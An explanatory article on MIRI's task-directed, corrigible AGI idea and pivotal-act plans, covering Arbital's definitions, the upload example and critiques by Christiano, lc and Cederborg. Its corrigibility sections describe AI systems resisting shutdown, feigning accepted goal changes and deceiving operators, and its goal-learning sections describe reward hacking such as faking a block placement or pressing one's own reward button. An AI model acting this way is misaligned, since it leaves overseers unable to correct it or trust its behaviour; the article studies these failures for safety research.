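# Task-limited corrigible AGI and pivotal-act plans

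## What a task AGI is and where the idea came from

A task AGI is a proposed kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most kinds of thinking people can do, or more. It would carry out limited jobs on people's orders and have no long-term plans of its own for the world. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on the idea from about 2015. They feared that somebody would eventually build a very powerful AI with the wrong goals, and that humanity would not survive it. They planned to build a safer system first and give it a single job, called a "pivotal act", large enough to stop everyone else from making that mistake. Its operators would be able to stop or change the system at any time. MIRI no longer places its hopes in this plan, and since about 2022, according to MIRI (2025), it has shifted from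 technical research to warning about the danger.

### The earlier aim: a Friendly AI

MIRI's first ambitions were much larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky looked into the question and decided he had been completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of how to build a very capable AI that does what is good for people, which it then called the Friendly AI problem and researchers now call alignment. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* used "Friendly" as a technical term for an AI that is benevolent because of how its designers built its goals. The institute took its present name in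 2013.

That left open what a Friendly AI should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his decision but fail to help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known the facts. Yudkowsky called this better-informed wish Fred's volition, and proposed that the AI estimate the volition of all humanity: what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a faint, muddled one held by 60%.

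Yudkowsky had no procedure for doing this. He wrote that the AI would take what it knew about Fred, possibly including a complete readout of his brain, and do "something complicated". He thought the hard part was giving a self-modifying AI any goal at all that did not end in disaster, rather than choosing which goal to give it. His example was an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, because those satisfy the goal it actually acquired.

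In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky advised anyone who found a genie to lock the bottle away unless the genie attended to volition as well as to spoken wishes. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous but granted it when he insisted, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him. About a decade later, he argued that a carefully restrained genie might be the wiser thing to build first.

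### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The vocabulary for that later argument came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts powerful AIs into "castes". *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes three of them. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow one. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, pursuing objectives that may reach far into the future. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal is a sovereign.

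Bostrom thought these castes differ in how people try to control them, not in what they could ultimately do. Each could more or less imitate the others, and the line between a genie and a sovereign is fine, since a genie ordered to make the world good forever would be doing a sovereign's job. He did not think it obvious which caste is safest. A genie depends heavily on whoever commands it, and a powerful agent with "domesticated" goals is still powerful, and its goals are still not ours. So we learn little from calling a system a genie until someone specifies what kind of command it may receive.

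### The definition of a task AGI and the case for building one

Yudkowsky supplied that restriction on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where he wrote much of the material on alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task AGI as one intended to follow a series of orders that originate with humans, each limited in scope. A task is limited if a bounded amount of effort and resources is enough to complete it, and if the system does not rank outcomes higher and higher as it spends more effort on them. Painting one car pink can meet these conditions, but making as many pink cars as possible cannot, because there is always another car to make.

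Arbital gives four reasons why a safe task AGI might be easier to build than a safe sovereign. First, the system can ask its user questions before and during the task. Second, its abilities can be limited to what the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Third, its tasks are limited in space and time. Fourth, its operators have less to specify. It is difficult to specify "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing the patients, but it may be much simpler than specifying everything humans value.

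Each of these comes with a condition. Questions help only if the system notices that its situation is ambiguous. Its powers can in principle be limited, if someone solves the safety problems involved in doing so. The simpler description helps only if the operators can find a task that is both describable and pivotal. According to Arbital, a task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" while leaving the AI enough power to perform a pivotal act.

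The restriction also creates a risk that Arbital calls moral hazard. Whoever commands a task AGI holds unusual power for as long as it is in use, and may be tempted by that power. With a sovereign, the temptation arises mainly during development, perhaps before the builders have any special power. Yudkowsky also worried that people who start from task AGIs tend to dismiss problems too early. He thought they should first list everything that could go wrong with a sovereign, then check which of those problems a task AGI really makes easier.

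In the discussion under the Arbital page, a critic doubted that the gain was large. The critic compared the genie with an "act-based" agent, which predicts what instruction a person would give and follows that prediction. The critic argued that the genie's only advantage is that it avoids errors in predicting people, and that most such errors would be harmless. In exchange, the genie needs a human in every medium- or long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. A defender replied that a genie needs to predict much less. For example, it could make a burrito in a cautious, low-impact way without being able to work out what humanity would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. The defender thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is a lot harder to build.

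He also conceded that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify. In that case, moving from a genie to a sovereign would add only about 1% to the work, and limiting the AI to small tasks would save very little. Neither party had a system to test this on.

### Painting every car on Earth pink

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a safe task AGI as one that you could safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The example is deliberately silly, but it makes it easier to see what performing a task safely would involve. The job is enormous and physical, and a child could understand it. Doing it properly would require at least the following:

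- The system has to acquire the intended goal. Suppose that the programmers hold a picture of a pink car up to a webcam. What reaches the system is a grid of pixels, and "produce more pink pixels" fits that evidence as well as "paint cars pink" does. So does "get the programmers to show me more pictures". Once the right goal is in there, the rest of the machinery still has to be working towards it.
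- It has to *just* paint the cars. It must not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car, or build a second AI that does these things on its behalf. An instruction to change as little else as possible brings troubles of its own: freezing everything within reach would satisfy it, and so would altering people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour.
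- It must not shoot the people standing between the sprayer and the car, or run them over by accident. It must not choose poisonous paint because poisonous paint is cheaper.
- It needs an abort button that stops the job as well as the computer. If the system is halfway through making nanomachines (machines on the scale of molecules) when somebody presses the button, the nanomachines have to switch off too. Arbital suggests calling a plan "abortable" if the system can at any time turn it, fairly quickly, into a plan with low impact.
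- It should not seek more intelligence or more resources than the painting requires, and it should ask before it develops a new technology or takes over resources that it does need.

Arbital presents this as a preliminary list, and its items depend on one another. For instance, the suggested abort button presupposes a sound measure of low impact, so any flaw in the measure would also make the button flawed.

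The first item has already caused trouble on a small scale. A commenter under the list retold a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose team had shown a robot how to put a block into a slot and trained it to recognise success. The robot then held the block where it looked to its cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. According to the commenter, the team fixed the problem by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints. The story is second-hand and the robot was harmless, and the fix was easy because people in the room could see where the block was.

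A critic in the same discussion doubted that all these requirements needed separate solutions. The critic argued that a person who saw a plan with huge side effects would reject it, and a learning system could learn from such rejections that huge side effects are bad. Learned methods had also done better than hand-coded ones in the history of AI. The defender of the list had no objection to trying both approaches at once, but he worried that the disagreement might not be testable in time. A simple system might learn a concept perfectly, as measured on a test set similar to its training set. That wouldn't test the most important assumption, which is that the concept still holds when a far more capable system applies it to a far bigger job.

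### Why a machine might resist correction

Two further ideas explain why the list includes an abort button and a limit on resources. Someone who hires a painter does not usually expect the painter to resist being sent home.

The first is instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same means to be useful for very different goals. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. This is true even if its designers gave it no wish to survive, and it requires no malice or emotion. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version of the argument, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". More money, more computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for nearly any goal.

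MIRI wanted corrigibility in its place, meaning that the AI accepts correction, change and shutdown from its operators without resisting or manipulating them. Arbital's *Corrigibility* illustrates the problem with an AI that collects stamps, whose operators decide that it should collect bottle caps instead. The change would lead to fewer stamps, so it is bad by the standard of the AI's current goal. An ordinary goal-directed system therefore has a reason to block the change, or to keep its old goal while letting the operators believe that the change went through.

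Corrigibility, as described on Arbital, requires more than a working off switch. The system should not deceive its operators, especially about anything that might make them want to modify it, and should not obscure its reasoning. If it builds other systems or delegates work to them, it should keep the whole arrangement correctable. The aim is a system with no incentive to resist correction, rather than one that looks for ways to resist and finds none. Arbital treats how to specify such a system as an open question, and mathematicians have had trouble even with the narrow case of a shutdown button.

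"Corrigibility" has no single settled meaning. In his essay *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano credits the idea to Yudkowsky and the name to Robert Miles. He uses the word more broadly, for an AI that actively helps people find their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Arbital deliberately leaves active help out of its main definition, since operators might not want a powerful AI taking an active part in its own shutdown.

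### The plan as a chain

The plan has five steps. First, the operators choose an act that is big enough to matter and small enough to count as a task. Second, they describe it to the system so that it acquires the goal they intended. Third, they restrain the system so that it uses no more effort, power or knowledge than the act needs and disturbs little else. Fourth, they keep it correctable so that they can stop it and try again if any of this goes wrong. Finally, they run it once to carry out the act.

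A failure at one step can undo the others. Correctability is supposed to catch mistakes in the description and the restraints, but the designers have to get it right too, and a system without it would have a reason to fake it. The operators could practise on small jobs involving cars or burritos, but not on the pivotal act, because doing it even once changes the world permanently. The description, the restraints and the correctability would therefore all have to work on a job the system had never done.

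## The pivotal act and how much power it needs

The plan starts with the choice of act because the act determines how capable the AI has to be, and every extra capability is one more thing that can go wrong. Arbital's *Pivotal act* says the central question for any limited AI is which act matters enough while still letting the builders make a much safer system than one that does everything. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it are both safe, but neither will stop anybody from building a dangerous AI.

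### A narrow definition and the reason for it

Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference over the same span. Nobody can measure effects a billion years ahead, so in practice people use a looser description from the same page, which covers good events that "upset the current gameboard" by settling a win or making one drastically more likely.

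Yudkowsky "guarded" this definition, meaning that he kept it narrow because he expected people to stretch it. Suppose that a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". Making something smarter than yourself safe is very hard, and a researcher may have no idea how to start, but can finish a paper about robotic cars putting truck drivers out of work. So the researcher argues that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that hostile countries are more likely to have an AI arms race. Even if all of that is true, truckers' jobs are only one of many influences on economic growth, which is itself only one influence on whether countries race, so the effect on humanity's survival is tiny. Researchers need a guarded word because they can't calculate the effect of each project.

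Arbital applies the same test to a proposed AI, an oracle so tightly confined that it can only prove theorems that people chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and throws it away, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This oracle might well be safe. It might also help mathematics, which might help alignment research, but nobody has found a theorem whose provability would save the world. According to Arbital, MIRI would have made the oracle a high priority if somebody had thought of such a theorem.

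The meaning of "pivotal" has also changed. It originally covered any event that settled the world's fate, including an AI killing everyone, so a "pivotal event" in older texts may be a disaster. Researchers kept needing a word for the good events alone, and since late 2021 they have used "pivotal" only for those. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recounts in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) that the term appeared on Arbital in 2015 and spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Raemon thought that most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition.

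### Aces in a deck of cards

Arbital explains the idea with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people. A red ace means things go well, and a black ace means catastrophe. All other AI products, such as chess programs and voice assistants, are ordinary cards. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up.

Most cards in this picture don't change the likely result. If one ace in ten is red, the first ace has a 10% chance of being red, whether the deck holds five ordinary cards or five thousand. Adding ordinary cards or dealing 1% more slowly only makes the game longer. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would go on. A joker that kept all aces from ever appearing would be hugely significant, but not necessarily good, since it would rule out the red ones too.

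Arbital also says that a card raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. This exclusion is the most debatable part of the scheme, because forty such cards would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. The analogy also gives no value to a longer game, though people could use the extra time to learn how to make more of the aces red. Much of the criticism of pivotal acts is based on these two points.

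Arbital sets a high bar for a pivotal act. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) or making a billion dollars on the stock market wouldn't qualify. These would all be impressive, but they would leave the alignment problem unchanged. Arbital also excludes an expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very clever. Making the best enhanced people significantly smarter than anyone alive would qualify. Arbital places two examples in between: a gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120, and a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies.

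A task AGI could perform a pivotal act by preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable damage. Another option is copying human minds into computers, the example Arbital develops in most detail.

### Fifty researchers at ten thousand times normal speed

In this example, the builders have a genie that can build molecular nanotechnology, but they have kept it from modelling human minds in great detail. The operators order it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them on a computer at high speed, with as little error as possible. The genie has to design it without simulating whole human brains as test cases. The operators then use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

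In one calendar year, each researcher would live through 10,000 years, so the group would do 500,000 researcher-years of work. If a rival were six months away from a dangerous AGI, each researcher would have 5,000 years to work before it was ready, without the genie interfering with the rival's computers.

Hiring 500,000 ordinary researchers for a year would give the same total research time, but none of them could follow a line of thought for longer than a year. The uploads could do work in which each result depends on the one before, and check it without hurrying. They might still fail to solve alignment, but Arbital counts the upload as pivotal because it would greatly improve their chances.

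The example also shows how much a "limited" AI has to be able to do. Nobody knows how to build such a scanner, so the genie would have to invent both the scanner and the tools for making it. The technology that the operators use to save the world could also cause a catastrophe if someone else used it. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes a scenario in which somebody uses a very detailed brain scan to work out the brain's algorithms, which quickly leads to a brain-like AI with the wrong values.

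### Reasoning backwards from a good outcome

MIRI (2017) explained where such an act would fit in a statement of strategy that accompanied its fundraiser that year. The statement starts from a good outcome and asks, at each stage, what most likely came before it:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about. MIRI thought that people could say very little about this with confidence, and that anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
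2. Before that, there is a stable period in which people can improve their judgement and perhaps solve the full alignment problem for AIs that act on their own.
3. Before the stable period can begin, the acute risk period has to end. This is the time during which some actor could destroy humanity by building a misaligned AGI.
4. Ending it requires a new technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have task-directed AGI systems develop it.
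6. Developers therefore need a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities that it needs for ending the acute risk period.
7. A well-run project builds this system while it has a technical lead over everyone else, and its developers understand in detail how the system solves problems.
8. Earlier still, leading researchers have steered the field towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align.

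The seventh step requires the project to keep its work secure and its research closed, and to have trustworthy leaders who care about the common good. The project also needs a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers should be able to say what all the advanced computation in their system is for, much as the builders of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions.

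The fifth step matters most for how much power is needed. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period. It also expected a "reasonably small" set of science and engineering tasks to be enough. But the statement doesn't name the technology or the tasks, so readers couldn't judge how capable the minimal system would have to be, and it could still be extremely powerful.

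The eight steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things turned out well, and MIRI's own research concerned the eighth step. Rob Bensinger clarified this in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* after some readers took the steps for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. The claim is weaker than it looks, since the most likely path to a good outcome may still be unlikely.

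Other readers had misread "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was recommending a weak system as a substitute for careful safety work. Bensinger answered that developers should make the system as safe as they can and also give it no more ability than the job requires. A good design should work, or fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than its makers intended.

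In the discussion that followed, a commenter asked whether developers could safely run a system with one unsolved problem if they kept it below the scale at which they expected the problem to appear. The reply was that a developer who has to rely heavily on this with a first AGI is probably in a very bad position, and that it is much better to have a system that never searches for solutions to problems its makers don't want solved than one that searches for them and fails because it lacks the hardware.

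### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak act exists

One way to make the plan safer is to find a "weak pivotal act", an act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argued that no such act exists.

He expected that about two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world with an AGI, about five others would be able to as well. Building only a weak, safe system would not stop them. A sponge is very safe too, he wrote, but building one won't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. He argued that the leader therefore has to use its AGI to stop the rest while few others have one.

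Yudkowsky argued that if a pivotal act could be carried out by an AI too weak to be dangerous whatever its goals, people should do it themselves now. He thought they couldn't, because other people who are about equally capable don't want them to succeed. An AI that overcomes this opposition must come up with something that people were not close to working out for themselves. He thought that any AI able to do this would be dangerous unless its makers had successfully designed it not to be.

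His standard example of a large enough act was "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most advanced AI. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would require, not as a proposal. He thought aligning an AI to do it would be needlessly difficult, because tiny machines would have to find chips all over a very complicated world. He also used the example to test alignment proposals, by asking whether the proposed method could align a system strong enough to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He wrote that many proposals fail at once, because the system either couldn't do it or wouldn't be easy to align.

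Yudkowsky gave another reason for the example in a comment on Andrew Critch's post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such acts are frightening. Other proposals may sound milder only because nobody has spelled out what they involve, and until somebody does, nobody can tell whether they are milder.

This is a good argument against anyone who proposes a harmless use of AI without saying how it would stop the next developer. Its weakest step is from "people can't do this" to "an AI that can do it is dangerous". People may fail at a job because it needs an idea nobody has had, or because it needs a million hours of competent, tedious work that nobody has time to do. An AI might supply the hours without being smarter than people in a way that makes it dangerous.

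In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc writes that by about April 2026, AI models were much better than him at security research. They could read an application's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases before he had sat down to work. Yet he would have understood basically everything they did if they had explained it. His example shows that an AI can be more useful than a person without thinking thoughts that the person could not follow, though finding software flaws is very far from stopping all dangerous AI projects.

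### Whether many smaller contributions could be enough

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted much of the danger, including a good chance that powerful AIs would deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, but he called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AIs could advance alignment research and demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned ones are. They could also use up the "free energy" (presumably things like badly guarded computers and easy profits) that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Together, these contributions could greatly reduce the risk even if none of them was pivotal.

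Christiano also disagreed about the order in which abilities will appear. He expected AIs to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes well before they could double the speed of AI research. By then, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Before any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he expected other AIs either to have killed people in more mundane ways or to have radically advanced human research. If he is right, the world will be much better equipped than it is today by the time somebody needs to stop a dangerous AGI, and "burn all GPUs" is a poor guide to the power required.

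He conceded that this doesn't remove the problem, since it is fair to ask why AIs should be able to solve alignment if people can't. Defenders of pivotal acts have two further answers. First, attack may be easier than defence, in which case aligned AIs as strong as the misaligned ones would not be enough. Second, an AI that helps with alignment research can also help somebody build a more dangerous AI sooner, so the contributions may cancel out.

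Four years later, lc mostly agreed with Christiano. He thought the phrase "pivotal act" makes readers overestimate how powerful an AI must be before it can help. Getting AI development paused, or producing an aligned AI that can build and align its successor, requires different skills from burning all GPUs. He also credited Christiano with foreseeing that companies would train AI systems on many small tasks with quick feedback, and that people would then combine those abilities in larger research projects. That forecast has held up well, which is evidence against the picture of a lone AI that has to invent everything at once. It doesn't show whether the useful work will be enough to end the acute risk period.

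Much of the discussion under lc's post concerned whether developers can make an AI good at safety work without making it dangerous. Yudkowsky had argued that they can't train a system to drive red cars but not blue ones. lc replied that AI companies now spend billions of dollars training models for particular tasks, and that models improve much faster at those tasks than at others. One commenter thought that such training raises a model's ability at those tasks only slightly above its general level. Models had become best at software engineering, which helps people build more powerful AI, but remained poor at the conceptual work that alignment needs. Another commenter pointed to published results in automated safety research that he considered stronger than anything comparable in automated AI development. The reply was that those results are not typical examples of the work needed to align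 a superintelligence.

Part of this dispute is about how much of the gain from training on one kind of task carries over to other kinds. lc was sure that the AI companies had measured this, but nobody in the discussion had the figure.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) shows how far some researchers have moved from the guarded definition. It proposes several "pivotal acts" for AIs that only make predictions. Such a model could produce safety research directly, or help persuade people of the danger, provided the statements it promotes are true. It could also forecast technologies unrelated to AI, which might be extremely lucrative, and its owners could spend the money on safety work or on drawing researchers away from making AI more powerful. Arbital lists making a billion dollars as something that does *not* count as a pivotal act. The money might still do a lot of good, but calling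 it pivotal assumes that enough ordinary help can change the outcome, which Yudkowsky denies.

### Whether stopping rivals would buy enough time

In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024), Thomas Cederborg argues that even a successful pivotal act may gain less time than it appears to. He assumes nearly ideal conditions, in which a group of people with technologically enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that uploads them and permanently removes the threat from every rival project. The AI keeps them calm and sane, and it guarantees that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal they give it. The group may launch a sovereign if a majority agrees.

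Even with no outside enemy left, the group has a reason to hurry. It has been improving its enhancement method in stages, trying each new version on only a quarter of its members. After the upload, the members who received the newest version realise that it has changed their values. The others could find out at any moment and take away these members' vote. These members can accept that, or they can persuade everyone to launch a sovereign now, while they still have a say in the details. They are the most capable minds in existence and probably very persuasive. A popular proposal for the sovereign's goal already exists, and nobody has found a serious flaw in it.

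Cederborg's example of a hidden flaw comes from a later version of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for a sovereign's goal. According to Cederborg, this version gives a lot of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. The proposal was fairly prominent, but the problem went unnoticed for many years. He also doubts that people who are good at making an AI pursue a chosen goal will necessarily be good at finding flaws in that goal. He points out that putting a man on the moon takes a different skill from predicting how the project will affect society.

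The scenario is elaborate, and Cederborg acknowledges that every added detail makes it less likely. He offers it as a counterexample to the assumption that people will have plenty of time once outside pressure is gone. It works as a counterexample, but we can't infer from it how often such a group would fall out. In MIRI's chain, the failure occurs between the third step and the second, because the acute risk period has ended but the stable period doesn't follow. The fifty uploaded researchers would each get their 10,000 years only if they could keep one another from acting early.

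The post's original title was "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time", and one reader objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another reader answered with Arbital's upload example, which counts as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail. Cederborg dropped the term anyway, because his scenario leaves open whether launching the limited AI was a good thing. Anyone trying to carry out the plan would face the same difficulty, because the definition depends on how things eventually turn out, so the operators can't be sure beforehand that their act is pivotal.

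The same pressure could arise without uploads or altered minds. In Cederborg's other example, ordinary citizens control the limited AI and may launch a sovereign if two-thirds of them vote for it. One side has enough votes today, but its share shrinks every year. It has a reason to launch before it loses its two-thirds majority, even if nobody has properly examined the sovereign's goal. Cederborg therefore wants people to start looking for flaws in proposed goals now, before anyone builds an AI to give them more time.

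## Telling the system what the task is and limiting what it knows

Once the operators have chosen an act, they have to convey it to the system as a goal. Arbital's examples of this step are far smaller than uploading fifty researchers. In *Goal-concept identification*, the system has to give Sally a strawberry, and the only problem considered is how to convey "strawberry" so that she doesn't get a plastic or poisonous one. Preventing the system from mugging somebody to get the strawberry is a separate problem. The exercise also skips philosophical doubts about what counts as a strawberry, because people recognise strawberries well enough as long as nobody is trying to fool them.

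A goal concept here is a rule that picks out the states of the world in which the job is done. Paul Christiano commented that such problems would be hard to discuss, or even to tell apart, without a rough description of the whole system. The reply was that the questions make sense for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. It is less clear that a neural network trained by trial and reward has a separate, identifiable goal.

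### Pointing at a strawberry

The obvious method is to show the system labeled examples of strawberries and other things, but this has the same problem as the pink cars. A system that learned the goal of seeing certain pixels could hold a photograph in front of its own camera. The operators want it to learn a goal about whatever *caused* the pixels. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* suggests a small test, which is to build a program that can fool its own senses and show that it pursues the real object anyway.

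Even a system that looks for causes may pick the wrong one. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky imagines two people training the system. User1 puts objects on a pedestal in front of the webcam, and User2 watches from a control room and presses a button when she sees a strawberry. Each press ends a chain of events: a farm grows a strawberry, User1 puts it on the pedestal, User2 sees it, she judges that it is a strawberry, and her finger presses the button. The users mean the strawberry, but the system could attach its goal to any link in the chain.

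Yudkowsky argued that the later links fit the data better. If User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, the concept of a strawberry can't explain the resulting label, but "whatever makes the button go down" explains it and the labels on all the strawberries. It also explains the label on any fake that fools her. A system judged only on how well it predicts the labels will therefore learn a concept of button presses, which it could satisfy with a convincing plastic strawberry or a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

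Experiments make this worse. If the system presses the button itself to find out whether that counts, it will find that it does. Adding a third person to overrule fakes doesn't solve the problem, since a capable system could deceive that person too.

The argument assumes that the system selects concepts for accuracy alone. A learner that also prefers simple concepts might settle on strawberries, because a model of User2's mind and footing adds a lot of complexity to explain one scarf. This defence probably weakens as the system becomes more capable. If it already has a good model of User2 for other reasons, using that model here adds almost no complexity.

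Yudkowsky considered forbidding the learned concept to pass through the system's model of User2. He worried that the forbidden content would return as some very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that amounts to "would fool User2". Still, he thought the designers might be able to manage the problem, for example by freezing the complexity of the strawberry concept once the system had learned it well enough.

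### Drawing the concept narrowly

Another approach is to make the system cautious about what it counts as a success. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a guessing game. Somebody has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit these answers:

| Rule | What it accepts | How simple it is |
|---|---|---|
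| All odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers, including −1 and 9^999 | Very simple |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Nine numbers | Simple |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Seven numbers | Slightly less simple |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Four numbers | A bare list |

An ordinary learner tends towards "all odd numbers", which includes 9^999, a number nothing like the examples. The bare list is useless because it never accepts anything new. A conservative concept is one of the two rules in the middle, simple but with as few members as possible. How simple a rule is depends on what the learner already knows. One commenter doubted that seven numbers were enough to justify using the concept of a prime.

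In a practical example, the operators show the system five burritos and five other things, and ask for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the counterexamples contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that fits the examples need not exclude it. The operators could add a burrito containing the toxin to the counterexamples, but then they would also have to think of ricin and radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, they wouldn't need to list every poison, because the five good burritos contained none.

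Commenters suggested that this was just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives, perhaps a hundred times the penalty for false negatives. That isn't enough, because the errors that matter are in cases nobody has labelled yet. In the number game, "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven answers, so even an enormous penalty for mistakes gives the learner no reason to prefer a narrower rule.

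Plans can be conservative too. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, not by assembling it with nanomachines, and would flag any unusual step for a person to check. But a powerful search may still find a terrible plan within narrow limits. In Arbital's example, a system that must produce smiles using only familiar means might give people heroin.

Pivotal acts pose a more basic difficulty. Nobody has ever built a device that uploads a human mind, so the operators have no good examples to show the system. Nearly every step in designing such a device would be unusual, so a conservative system would have to refuse the job or ask for approval so often that its operators would be checking an entire new technology.

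### Noticing when the examples fit two concepts

Operators could also have the system ask what they meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* starts from a machine-learning fable about a neural network that was trained to spot tanks hidden in a forest. All the photographs with tanks came from sunny days and all those without came from cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine.

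The usual way of asking questions would not have revealed this. A learner normally asks about borderline cases of the concept it already has. Here it would show the user meaningless images of medium brightness, and the user would say that they weren't tanks. The learner would conclude that only very bright images count, so it would still be classifying images by brightness.

The operators want a system that notices that "tanks" and "sunny days" both fit and asks which one they meant. Arbital suggests blocking the first concept the system learned and seeing whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same photographs. Another suggestion is to generate random examples of the learned concept and check whether anything distinguishes them from the real ones. Sunny pictures without tanks would reveal the mistake. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman later announced that the developer Aligned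 AI had identified the tank ambiguity automatically. A reader who asked for technical details was told they would appear in a forthcoming paper.

### Christiano's case for learning it from people

Christiano doubted that the car-painting requirements needed separate solutions. He argued that setting everything up as a learning problem turns vague philosophical questions into precise technical ones. He also argued that people should leave problems that better learning systems might solve for the future, and work on the parts that learning can't address.

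On the burrito problem, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, which he felt hopeless about, the designers hope that the system extends "burrito" to new cases as they intended. In the second, a burrito is defined as whatever some judging process would accept, and the designers can run that process. A system that can learn what is *definitely* a burrito will then produce definite burritos because those earn the reward, so nobody has to build in conservatism.

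This moves the difficulty to the judge. In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano pointed out that if the judge checks only 1% of cases, it can use fifty times as much computing power on each one as the burrito maker does and raise the total computing power used by only about half. It could also inspect the maker's computations and assess each step of a plan before the maker carries it out. Yudkowsky asked what happens if the maker uses a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of, or seizes control of the reward. Christiano regarded finding a winning strategy for the judge as the biggest open problem in his approach.

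### The pseudo-genie

The two of them argued most closely about whether a genie needs a person to give it orders at all. Christiano's argument on Arbital goes like this:

1. Take any design for a genie that behaves safely while people supervise it.
2. Turn it into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the genie would have consulted a person or given one a chance to step in, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. The rest of the time it predicts what the person would have said and acts as if they had said it.
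3. The weak claim: the pseudo-genie causes a catastrophe only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would have caused one too.
4. The strong claim: if the person behaves sensibly, an ordinary inaccuracy isn't enough. The prediction has to be obviously and badly wrong.
5. So anyone who can build a safe genie has a fairly clear path to one that hardly needs people.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Christiano argued that a system doesn't have to understand all of human values to know that its user would not give an order that predictably kills the user. He made one exception, for a system that might make absurd predictions because it suspects it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user.

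Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim but doubted it would be much use. He expected most genies worth building to be unable to predict people reliably at the most critical moments, so the conversion would fail there. Even a good predictor might go wrong if it had simulated the last 99 exchanges, since the real person would know nothing about them.

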